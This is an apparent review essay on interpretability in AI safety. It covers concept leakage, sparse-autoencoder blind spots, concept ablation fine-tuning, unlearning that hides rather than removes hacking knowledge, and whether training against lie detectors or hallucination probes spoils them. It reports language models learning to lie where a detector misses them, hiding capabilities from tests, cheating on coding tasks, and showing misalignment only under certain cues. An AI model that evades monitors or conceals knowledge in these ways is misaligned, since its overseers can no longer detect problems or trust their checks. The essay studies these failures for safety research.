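The simplest repair is to round every score to yes or no. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tried this on artificial data in which the concepts were useless by design, and accuracy fell to near 50 per cent, as it should. Rounding reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than they expected. Ten yes-or-no concepts can form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns, and Steerling-8B has more than 33,000 concepts.

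*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses the cause. Ordinary training requires each internal variable to contain its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. The proposed fix also trains a network to predict the variable from the concept, and penalises the model for whatever that network can't predict. In the arthritis example, both patients have a bone spur, so the best prediction for both is 0.82, and each score is off by 0.01. Because this error is so small, the penalty would need a large weight to remove the code.

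Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the answers worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classified people as male partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in a concept labelled "young". Ordinary accuracy tests would count that as a success. In November 2026, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* still described leakage as undermining both the meaning of the concepts and the effect of correcting them.

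A low leakage score can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs with a measure from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), where zero means that the predicted concepts reveal no more about the answer than the true ones would. The original bottleneck design scored 0.052 and two later designs scored about 0.1. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and hardly needs the labelled concepts.

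### Concept layers in language models

Language models with concept layers usually have a bypass of this kind by design, because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to write fluent text. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out in 2020 that if a model can also reach its answer through a side channel, someone who changes one concept can't be sure that the side channel isn't supplying the same information.

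In Steerling-8B, the side channel is the remainder $\rho(y)$, the part of a token's score that no concept accounts for. Suppose the honesty concept adds 1.3 to the score of "no" relative to "yes", and the remainder adds 2.0. If nothing else matters, the model writes "no" with a probability of

$$\sigma(1.3 + 2.0) \approx 0.96.$$

If a user deletes the honesty contribution, the probability of the honest answer drops only to $\sigma(2.0) \approx 0.88$, so the model still usually gives that answer. The reported contribution of 1.3 was correct, but most of the behaviour came from the unlabelled part.

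In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built a text-generating model with an unlabelled layer beside the concept layer. They trained the unlabelled layer so that a classifier couldn't recover the labelled concepts from it, which should make steering through the concepts more effective. However, a more powerful classifier might find concept information that the first one missed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) more strictly treats a bypass, such as this layer, as part of the concept representation, so the information it carries can count as leakage.

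### Readable neurons and what they may have hidden

An older experiment at Anthropic shows how information can escape from the readable part of a language model without anyone intending it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted a model whose individual neurons each responded to one recognisable thing. They replaced the function that sets how active each neuron is with a new one, SoLU:

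$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} \cdot \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

The softmax weakens a neuron's output when other neurons are similarly active. The input $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ comes out almost unchanged, but $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ shrinks to a quarter of its size. A concept that has its own neuron therefore keeps most of its signal, while a concept spread over many neurons loses most of it. Elhage and colleagues hoped that this would lead the model to represent each concept with its own neuron.

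To measure the result, the researchers showed evaluators about 20 passages on which a neuron fired strongly and gave them a minute or two to find one rule that covered at least 80 per cent of the firings. The evaluators were members of the research team but didn't know which model a neuron came from. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and some 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. This difference is about five neurons in samples of 60 and could easily be chance.

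With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers restored normal performance by adding LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's activity to a fixed size. But LayerNorm can also undo SoLU's effect. It gives the same output for $(0.02, 0, 0.02, 0)$ as for $(2, 0, 2, 0)$, so a concept that SoLU has made a hundred times weaker can return to full strength. The researchers examined the neurons before this step, but the rest of the model uses the activity after it.

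To see whether this happened in practice, one researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Weak activity was much more likely to come from unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and he knew which passages were which, but the effect was large. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the model was "smuggling" other concepts through weak activity, and that someone who looked only at the readable neurons could wrongly believe they had seen everything.

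They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Passages that strongly activate a neuron reveal little about its weak activity. This matters most when researchers design a model to score well on such passages, because unwanted concepts are then likely to end up in the weak activity.

The evidence for smuggling is incomplete. Elhage and colleagues took the drop and recovery in performance as a sign that models need superposition. If Cammarata is right about superposition, the recovery may have another cause, but the unrelated text in the faint activity would still need an explanation.

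### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A training method that works through SAE features has a similar blind spot. An SAE splits the model's activity into the part it can rebuild from its features and an error:

$$\mathbf{h} = \hat{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{e}$$

The later layers of the model use both. If some later component responds to the direction $\mathbf{w}$, the signal it receives is

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{h}} + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e}.$$

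Turning features up or down changes only the first term. The FSRL adapter, which made the larger Gemma model lose its mathematical ability, leaves $\mathbf{e}$ unchanged. If half the signal for flattery is in $\mathbf{e}$, an adapter that switches off every flattery feature leaves that half in place, and the list of adjusted features doesn't show it.

The overall size of the error is a poor guide to what it contains. A large error might consist entirely of unimportant activity, whereas an SAE could explain nearly everything and still miss a dangerous behaviour if the behaviour is rare. Suppose the squared length of the activity averages 100, and a direction for deliberate lying has strength 3 on one token in a thousand. Its share of the total is

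$$\frac{3^2 / 1000}{100} = 0.00009,$$

or 0.009 per cent. An SAE with a limited number of features may well leave this direction out, because features for commoner things reduce its loss more. It would then lose almost nothing on the usual measure of quality.

Changing features can also affect more than their labels suggest. A study listed by MATS, a research training programme, changed several SAE features at once to make models forget particular topics. The models did forget them, but the unwanted side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing method that adjusts the weights. The researchers concluded that SAEs or the methods for using them would have to improve before this approach could compete with the existing one.

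### Removing a concept while the model learns

The best evidence that labelled directions can carry a behaviour comes from concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They tested it on, among other things, the emergent misalignment that appears when a model learns to write insecure code.

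The researchers first look for directions in the model's activity that seem to represent unwanted concepts, using an SAE or a simpler statistical method, and select them by reading the text that activates each one. They then train the model on the insecure code as usual, but delete those directions from its activity throughout. For one direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, the activity becomes

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

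If $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{h}'$, the gradient that reaches the earlier layers through $\mathbf{h}$ is

$$\mathbf{g} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{v},$$

which has no component along $\mathbf{v}$. So the unwanted concept can't help the model fit the training data, and training has no reason to strengthen it at that point. The model has to learn the task some other way. After training, the researchers stop deleting the direction and use the model normally.

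CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold without changing the training data or making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The researchers chose directions for their meaning and blocked them, which changed how the model answered questions that weren't in the training data, so much of the misalignment must have depended on those directions. This result supports an explanation in terms of labelled parts much better than a good test score alone would.

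The result also seems to conflict with McGrath's warning that deleting the "pirate" directions from the gradient doesn't work. The difference is probably that a model can learn to write insecure code without any malice, but can't imitate pirate speech without learning to talk like a pirate. If so, CAFT should work well for concepts that are merely a convenient way to fit the data, and badly for those that the data directly reward. Flattery in preference data often belongs to the second group.

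A tenfold reduction still leaves some misaligned answers, which could come from directions nobody selected. There might also be misalignment that ordinary questions don't reveal. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three other remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and training with a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour. Some of the resulting models gave no misaligned answers on standard tests but did so when the prompt contained cues related to the original training. The remedies still made misbehaviour less common, even with the cues. These experiments were small and artificial, and they didn't include CAFT. But CAFT did well on the same kind of standard test, so it could have the same problem.

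### Knowledge that was only out of sight

Unlearning methods have a similar problem. Most of those that Shone and Dunlap tested in their November 2026 study for the Anthropic Fellows Program seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Their experiments also show how much hacking knowledge the models retained and what kept it out of their answers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives many of the figures.

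The usual test is a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. After unlearning, some of the models chose the right letter only about 25 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. For most of the questions they could answer before unlearning, 14 of the 23 models still gave the right answer the highest probability.

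凤凰网 describes two ways in which the knowledge was hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggered a scrambling of the internal calculation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In other models, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be suppressed just before the output. Neurons that had been active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, and several hundred times stronger with one method.

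The researchers could partly reverse both effects. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier behaviour made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activity raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

The study doesn't refute CAFT, because the unlearning methods were meant to remove knowledge a model already had, whereas CAFT is meant to influence what a model learns next. A model that ranks the right answer first may also be unable to help with a real attack, and blocking the answer is useful in itself. But the study makes a low score weaker evidence that a capability is gone. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft experiment with a similar result, in which changed questions and strategic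 prompts made forgetting look much less complete than standard tests had suggested.

The same research gives some hope of finding where a behaviour is. Shone and Dunlap found that recalling a fact involves many neurons rather than a single labelled part, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts, so they are still readable. For 15 of 18 facts, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model forget. When they made it forget that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead.

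They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to work out what 58 modified models had been secretly trained to do, giving it three attempts at each. It was right 40 per cent of the time when it could see only a model's output, and 61 per cent when it could also explore the main directions in which training had changed the model. Adding information about individual neurons raised this to 75 per cent. The researchers suggest this is because later training mostly reuses neurons whose roles were already fixed. If this holds for larger models and for behaviour that nobody deliberately trained in, labels written before the later training could remain useful afterwards.

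### Deleting deception and getting it back

The evidence is weaker for the opposite finding, that removing the features associated with a behaviour moves it elsewhere in the model. In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tried to delete deception from DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Steerling-8B. He used 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements to find SAE features associated with deception, deleted up to 50 of them, and then trained the model on only the false statements. He repeated this ten times.

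The deception score fell after every deletion and recovered during every round of training. The model also became worse at ordinary language. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the model and linked to its other abilities.

The experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. Training a model only on false statements should make it produce them again, whichever part of the model they come from. That training may also have caused the damage to the model's language, most of which happened during it. Kapelko acknowledges that he didn't delete random features for comparison. His score also measures how strongly SAE features respond to false statements, not how often the model makes them. "Deception" in this experiment meant giving a false answer when asked for one.

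He also ran into a problem that may matter more to developers. At first he blocked the same numbered features in every round, and perplexity jumped to 120. Training had changed the model so much that the old SAE no longer described it. A developer who labels an honesty feature, trains the model, and keeps reading the feature with the same SAE could have this problem without noticing.

### Giving a capability its own place

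Developers can decide before training where a capability will be stored, rather than searching for it afterwards. Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM, which sends what a model learns about each sensitive subject to a separate module. The researchers trained a model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the capability about as effectively as leaving that material out of training, and didn't reduce general performance. Restoring the knowledge with a little extra training was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never seen the material.

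This is much closer to what people hope for from a labelled part. The label "virology" describes what training put into the module, and the deletion experiment shows that little of the ability was elsewhere in the model. Honesty would be much harder to isolate this way. Developers can recognise a text about viruses and send it to the right module, but a model can be honest or dishonest about any subject, so it doesn't learn to tell the truth from a separate body of text.

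## Whether training on a feature ruins it as evidence

A developer can use a good honesty feature in two ways. Reading it after training gives some evidence about whether the model is honest, and adding its score to the reward during training may make the model more honest. Many people in AI safety think developers can't do both with the same feature, because a model trained to score well on it will score well afterwards whether or not it is honest.

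The best-known version of this argument appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds an "unaligned thought", such as a plan to deceive someone, the penalty falls when the model has fewer of these thoughts, but also when the thoughts are harder to detect. Training therefore encourages both. Yudkowsky concludes: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

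*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a rule that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew from the same reasoning in 2025. His rule lets developers train a model on its final output, but never on the method that produced the output or on the technique they use to inspect that method. Mowshowitz calls breaking this rule "The Most Forbidden Technique". Developers rely on the inspection technique to detect misbehavior. If they train on it, he argues, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer observe what they most need to know about the model.

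### What a clean reading proves

Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. Suppose a company trains 100 models, of which 70 are honest and 30 are dishonest. Its detector flags 27 of the dishonest models and none of the honest ones. If a model passes, the probability that it is honest is

$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{1 \times 0.7}{1 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3} \approx 0.96.$$

Now suppose the company trains the 27 flagged models against the detector until they all pass. This makes 18 of them honest, while the other 9 stay dishonest but no longer trigger the detector. The company has 88 honest models and 12 dishonest ones, and for any of them

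$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{1 \times 0.88}{1 \times 0.88 + 1 \times 0.12} = 0.88.$$

The training increased the number of honest models from 70 to 88, but every model now passes, so a pass no longer helps the company tell which ones are honest. Before the training, a pass raised the probability that a model was honest from 70 to 96 per cent. Afterwards, the probability is 88 per cent with or without the reading.

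The company could instead have thrown away the flagged models and trained new ones. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a blog post from March 2026, proposed comparing the two policies in this way. Let $a$ be the share of models that are honest, $c$ the share that are dishonest and caught, and $u$ the share that are dishonest and missed. Throwing away the caught models leaves a share $a/(a+u)$ of honest ones. If training against the detector really repairs a share $s$ of the caught models, it leaves $a + sc$. Since $a + c + u = 1$, training is the better policy only if

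$$s > \frac{a}{a+u}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $0.7/0.73 \approx 0.96$, so training would have to repair at least 26 of the 27 flagged models. A more trustworthy detector makes $u$ smaller, which raises this threshold, so a company gives up more by training on that detector.

If the company discards flagged models, it would need about 1.4 training runs for every model that passes, and even one run is extremely expensive for the largest models. A company that kept adjusting its methods until the detector stopped firing would also be selecting models that the detector misses, though much more slowly. The post's author objected that real models aren't simply honest or dishonest, and that what matters is how training changes one model's tendencies. That is fair, but the same calculation applies to a single model's answers if the developer blocks the flagged ones.

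We can't tell how large $s$ is from this argument, only from experiments. If training nearly always produces honesty, the benefit may outweigh the loss of evidence, but if it mostly produces undetected lies, Mowshowitz's rule is right.

### Training with a lie detector

The most thorough experiment comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label training data, then measured how often the trained models lied.

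The DolusChat dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. In one example, the model is an assistant for an entertainment app. Its instructions include a log entry showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. This makes lies easy to define but excludes subtler ones.

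The experiment imagines two groups of people who label the answers. Cheap labellers can't spot the lies and like them better than the truth. Expensive labellers can spot them. A probe, trained on 5 per cent of the data, reads the activity of the original model and sends suspicious answers to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave simulated both groups by giving each kind of answer a fixed reward: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. The probability that a labeller prefers the lie to the truth is then

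$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}.$$

This gives $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 73$ per cent for an undetected lie and $e^{-1}/(e^{-1} + e^1) \approx 12$ per cent for a detected one. The paper reports about 5 per cent for detected lies, which would fit a difference of 3 between the two rewards, not the stated 2. Either way, the labels discourage lies that the detector catches and encourage the rest. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best strategy is still to lie whenever the detector would miss it.

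They trained Llama 3.1 8B on these labels with two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model on the fixed pairs of answers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers of its own to each question and a reward model, trained on the same pairs, scores them. GRPO therefore lets the model explore answers that aren't in the dataset. The researchers also varied the detector's threshold, which changes the share of lies it catches. They report three of the resulting models in detail, each tested on 100 prompts:

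| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across the experiment, GRPO models lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies. DPO models lied in less than 25 per cent at realistic detection rates, and their lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. The original Llama model already lied in 22 per cent of its answers to these prompts. A DPO model that lies 20 per cent of the time is barely more honest than the original, so for some settings the DPO result shows only that training didn't make the model lie more.

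A short calculation shows that the deceptive GRPO models weren't just lying at random. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, an indiscriminate liar earns on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

Indiscriminate lying earns more on average than the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies ($t < 1/3$). With a detector that catches 57 per cent, it would earn 0.29, yet that model lied in 93 per cent of its answers. Training must have favoured the lies that the detector missed, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

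### Three conditions that favour honesty

Cundy and Gleave found that models were more likely to be honest when the detector caught more lies, the training method explored less, and a stronger KL penalty kept the trained model closer to an honest starting model. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, GRPO models with a weak KL penalty ($\beta$ below 0.05) told undetected lies about 90 per cent of the time. As $\beta$ increased, the share of lies fell towards zero. When the detector caught about 90 per cent of lies, $\beta$ mattered much less.

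The formula for the best policy, $\pi^* \propto \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$, helps explain the effect of the penalty. Suppose that 22 per cent of the starting model's answers are lies and that the detector catches 70 per cent of them. Then 6.6 per cent of its answers are undetected lies and 78 per cent are truthful. Under the best policy, the ratio of undetected lies to truthful answers is

$$\frac{0.066}{0.78}\, e^{(2-1)/\beta}.$$

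At $\beta = 1$ there are about 0.2 undetected lies for every truthful answer, so most answers are truthful. At $\beta = 0.25$ there are 4.6, and at $\beta = 0.1$ there are more than 1,800. A detector that catches 95 per cent of lies reduces the last figure only to about 310.

But $\beta = 0.1$ was the default in the experiment, and the GRPO model trained with a 95 per cent detector lied only 8 per cent of the time. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the exact ratios don't carry over, but the gap is still very large. Cundy and Gleave suspect that undetected lies were so rare in the data that the reward model didn't learn to recognise them. If so, this model stayed mostly honest because training failed to find the strategy with the highest reward.

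That kind of safety would be fragile. When the researchers used a reward model that learned more efficiently, the detector had to catch a larger share of lies before GRPO produced honest models. More capable models may also learn from fewer examples. But detectors seem to improve with model size, with AUROC rising from 0.981 for a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers trained models only up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend in how often they lied.

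A developer can't simply make the detector more sensitive either, because it would also flag more truthful answers. The probe for the 8-billion-parameter model caught about 91 per cent of lies when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of truthful answers. To catch more than 99 per cent of lies, it had to flag more than 10 per cent of truthful answers. In the main experiment, false alarms only take up the time of the expensive labellers, who correct them. Cundy and Gleave also tried a cheaper version in which the detector's output sets the reward without review, which is closer to rewarding a feature directly. The preliminary results were similar at most detection rates, but lying became more common again at detection rates above 90 per cent, where false alarms become numerous.

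The detector remained partly useful after training. Nearly all the lies from the deceptive GRPO model scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies, with more false alarms. So the raw score from the developer's honesty feature may still be informative even when a passing score is no longer evidence of honesty.

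Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors this way only if they catch more than 90 per cent of relevant lies. They also recommend a method like DPO, a strong KL penalty, and another detector kept out of training. The exact limits probably won't transfer to other models, because the experiment used one dataset, an artificial model of human preferences, and a detector trained on the same kind of example it later judged. Cundy and Gleave also deliberately made successful lies twice as valuable as the truth.

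### A detector chosen by its labels

The results would be more useful for judging labelled features if the detector had been built from them. Cundy and Gleave did build such a detector. They took a public collection of SAE features with written descriptions and selected 1,598 whose descriptions matched words such as "lie" and "deceit". They summarised each feature's activity over an answer by its maximum, minimum and average, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers.

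The SAE detector's AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the probe on raw activity. The researchers thought the labels might help most when examples were scarce, because someone had already picked out the relevant features. But with only 300 labelled examples, the SAE detector was again clearly worse. These tests used a familiar kind of lie. When Moustafa and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar kinds, they also found no general advantage for SAE features.

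A developer who chooses the SAE detector for its readable feature names will catch fewer lies at the same rate of false alarms. This matters more in training than it would in an audit, because a low detection rate was one of the conditions under which GRPO produced deceptive models. Cundy and Gleave didn't train a model with the SAE detector, so its effect on honesty is an inference. They also selected features by keyword, which would include features for text about lying, so a more careful selection might do better.

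### Goodfire's hallucination probes

The best evidence on the other side comes from Goodfire's RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), the first published test of the company's plan to guide training with interpretability. In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues used RLFR to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims a model makes up, in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

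The researchers started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemma answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and checked them by searching the web. The results served as labels for two probes that monitor Gemma's activity, one to locate claims and one to estimate whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to reconsider it and either keep, retract or correct it. In one example, Gemma corrected the number of World Series titles it had credited to the baseball player Babe Ruth from 12 to seven.

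Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections, again after learning from Gemini's judgements. During training, these reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The reward is the product

$$r = p \times \ell \times q,$$

where $p$ is the probe's estimate that the retraction or correction is a good one, and $\ell$ and $q$ are the original Gemma's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic. A text that pleases the probe ($p = 0.9$) but is nearly illegible ($\ell = 0.1$) therefore earns at most 0.09. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for the same job would have cost about $344,000.

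Hallucinations fell by 58 per cent when the trained model was used with the monitoring probes and the reward probes helped choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Most of that fall didn't come from the model becoming more truthful.

| What happened to the original hallucinations | Share |
|---|---|
| The trained model no longer produced them | 10% |
| Corrections earlier in the answer prevented them | 35% |
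| The model corrected or retracted them | 13% |
| They remained | 42% |

The original Gemma, with no extra training, hallucinated about 31 per cent less when the researchers gave it the same monitoring probes and inserted its corrections into the text. So training on the probes contributed a good deal to the whole system, but the trained model hallucinated only 10 per cent less without the probes. The 10 per cent figure is the relevant one for the claim that rewarding a feature makes a model more honest.

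Prasad and colleagues checked for unwanted side effects. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't cut its errors by claiming less. Gemini picked the trained model's answers over the original model's 50.9 per cent of the time, and the trained model's scores on standard tests hardly changed.

### What they checked about the probes

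The researchers also tested whether the monitoring probes still worked after training by running them on the trained model's own activity. With corrections inserted in the text, 85 per cent of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes found 56 per cent of all false claims. Without inserted corrections, the figures were 88 and 61 per cent. The probes therefore remained useful, though they missed about 40 per cent of false claims. These figures don't cleanly measure damage from training, because the probes also had to work on claims located by another probe instead of by Gemini. More importantly, the monitoring probes played no part in the reward, so the results provide little evidence about whether training on a probe spoils it.

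In a second check, the researchers had the reward probes choose the best of 32 corrections, first by reading the frozen copy's activity and then by reading the trained model's. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same both ways, so training had not changed the activity in a way that disrupted the probes' ranking. The researchers made this comparison on only one training run.

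In its own article, Goodfire concludes that the model changed its behaviour far more easily than its internal representations, but calls the result "only a first data point", which seems right. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change the result. Their final measurements also relied on Gemini, which had supplied the probes' training labels, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could go undetected. They audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

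Prasad and colleagues say their method works mainly because the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own internal activity and has to change what it writes. But even an unaltered copy can misjudge a text. In the lie detector experiment, the detector also read the original model's activity, and some of the models still ended up lying in more than 85 per cent of their answers.

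The incentives probably explain more of the difference. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a model received twice the reward for an undetected lie as for the truth. In Goodfire's experiment, a model could get nearly the full reward honestly, since it could always retract a claim it didn't know to be true. The reward was not designed to favour false corrections over good ones. Honesty rewards in commercial training would fall between the two, because people sometimes prefer a confident falsehood.

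### A reward that rose without helping

A feature can fail as evidence once a system optimizes for it, even if nobody has trained on it. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes an experiment in a simulator with Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Several SAE features in the model tracked the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers therefore used the features as a reward. Without retraining the model, they had it propose several short sequences of movements and chose the one with the highest SAE score.

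The scores rose well above those of randomly chosen movements, but the robot didn't do better:

| How the robot chose its movements | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal method | 4 of 4 |
| The researchers' own sampling method | 3 of 4 |
| Highest SAE score | 1 of 4 |
| Random choice | 1 of 4 |
| Highest score on random features | 1 of 4 |

Four episodes per condition are far too few to show that the SAE reward did harm. If four successes fell at random among the eight episodes, they would split three to one or more unevenly between the conditions about half the time. The experiment is better evidence for the weaker claim that a feature can accompany success and be easy to raise without success rising too.

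The model's weights never changed, so the features could not have drifted or become harder to read. They were most likely by-products of the model doing well rather than causes of it, as the flagpole's shadow is a by-product of its height in the objection to Hempel. An honesty feature could have the same fault before any training begins, and a developer would then learn very little from a rise in its score.

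### Nanda's case for finding out

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda says he thinks the forbidden-technique argument assumes too much. All training optimises a measurable stand-in for good behaviour. Developers accept this when the stand-in is the model's output, although outputs can mislead too. Nanda sees no principled reason to treat internal activity differently, and thinks the right approach depends on facts that nobody has yet established. For instance, researchers don't know how much harder it is for training to make a probe unreliable when gradients can't be calculated through the probe.

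Nanda distinguishes between frozen and retrained probes. If a developer trains against one fixed probe, the model's activity may shift so that this probe stops working, but a new probe trained on the finished model could probably still find the concept. If the developer retrains the probe every 100 steps, training keeps pushing against whatever the latest probe can read. Nanda expects retraining to change behaviour more effectively but also to do more damage, because it puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. One commenter doubted that the model would become hard to probe, arguing that if it has so far changed only in ways that a new probe can follow, it will probably continue to do so.

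There is some evidence that a frozen probe can become less accurate even when the model isn't trained against it. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review from July 2026, describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks through ordinary reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe trained on examples of the cheating scored 1.00. This supports Nanda's belief that developers can often replace a spoiled probe. It also means leaving a feature out of training doesn't guarantee its old label will still apply.

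Nanda's other main point is that it matters what developers use the feature for. If a model can perform well on its training data only by misbehaving, gradient descent will find a way around any weak obstacle. But if the model can also perform well without misbehaving, the obstacle only has to make misbehavior harder to learn. He thinks this is why CAFT, which blocks unwanted directions during training, works fairly well.

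He is also less worried about training for harmless goals, such as tidier code, than about training on deception detectors. He questions how much evidence developers would lose, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and, when he wrote the essay in early 2026, he regarded the use of interpretability in safety reports as experimental.

### The critics' answer to Nanda

Critics who replied to Nanda's essay said he had missed the main point, that developers need a detector that isn't used in training. If developers train only on a model's outputs, they can still check its written reasoning and its internal activity for signs of a problem. But if they also train on the internal activity and the signs disappear, they have no deeper layer to check, so they can't tell whether the problem is gone or just hidden.

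Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques. If a simple probe stops working, a more complex one or a probe for a related concept may still work. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* argues that developers may train on some measures as long as they keep others for checking that don't fail along with them. In the example with 100 models, a second detector that independently caught 90 per cent of the 12 remaining dishonest models would raise the probability that a passing model is honest from 88 to about 99 per cent. If it missed the same models as the first, the probability would stay at 88 per cent.

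Another objection is that the burden of proof is inverted. One critic expects AI companies to adopt a useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. The critic pointed out that Anthropic had trained on its models' written reasoning before the risks were clear. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for hidden misbehaviour and that he would like them to. This answers the objection only if companies wait for the results before adopting the technique.

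One commenter in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* went further, arguing that Goodfire's broader plan of choosing which parts of a training update to keep helps only if developers know and correctly interpret every part. Otherwise the training pressure would move into the parts they don't understand. No current method meets that standard, given how much activity SAEs leave unexplained. But complete understanding isn't always necessary. Cundy and Gleave's detector also left most of the model unexplained, and under favourable conditions the training still produced honest models.

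### Where the score enters the training

Much of the disagreement comes back to Nanda's distinction between putting a detector's score in the loss and putting it in the reward. If the score $s$ is part of the loss, the gradient contains the term

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \mathbf{h}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}}{\partial \theta},$$

which acts on the activity $\mathbf{h}$ directly through the weights $\theta$. If the score is part of the reward, the update (leaving out the KL penalty) is

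$$\mathbb{E}\big[r'(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $r'$ only sets how strongly to reinforce each answer, and the gradient doesn't pass through the detector. The model's internal activity can still change as a side effect of learning to write different answers, so keeping the gradient out of the detector removes the most direct pressure on it but not all of the pressure.

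*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks four arrangements by how much bad behaviour they are likely to fix for each bit of damage to the detector:

| Arrangement, from worst to best | What training can do to the activity that the detector reads |
|---|---|
| Score in the loss | Change it directly |
| Score in the reward, read from the model in training | Change it as a side effect |
| Score in the reward, read from a frozen copy | Change only the text that the copy reads |
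| Separate systems for beliefs and desires (Byrnes) | Nothing directly, since the reward trains only the desires |

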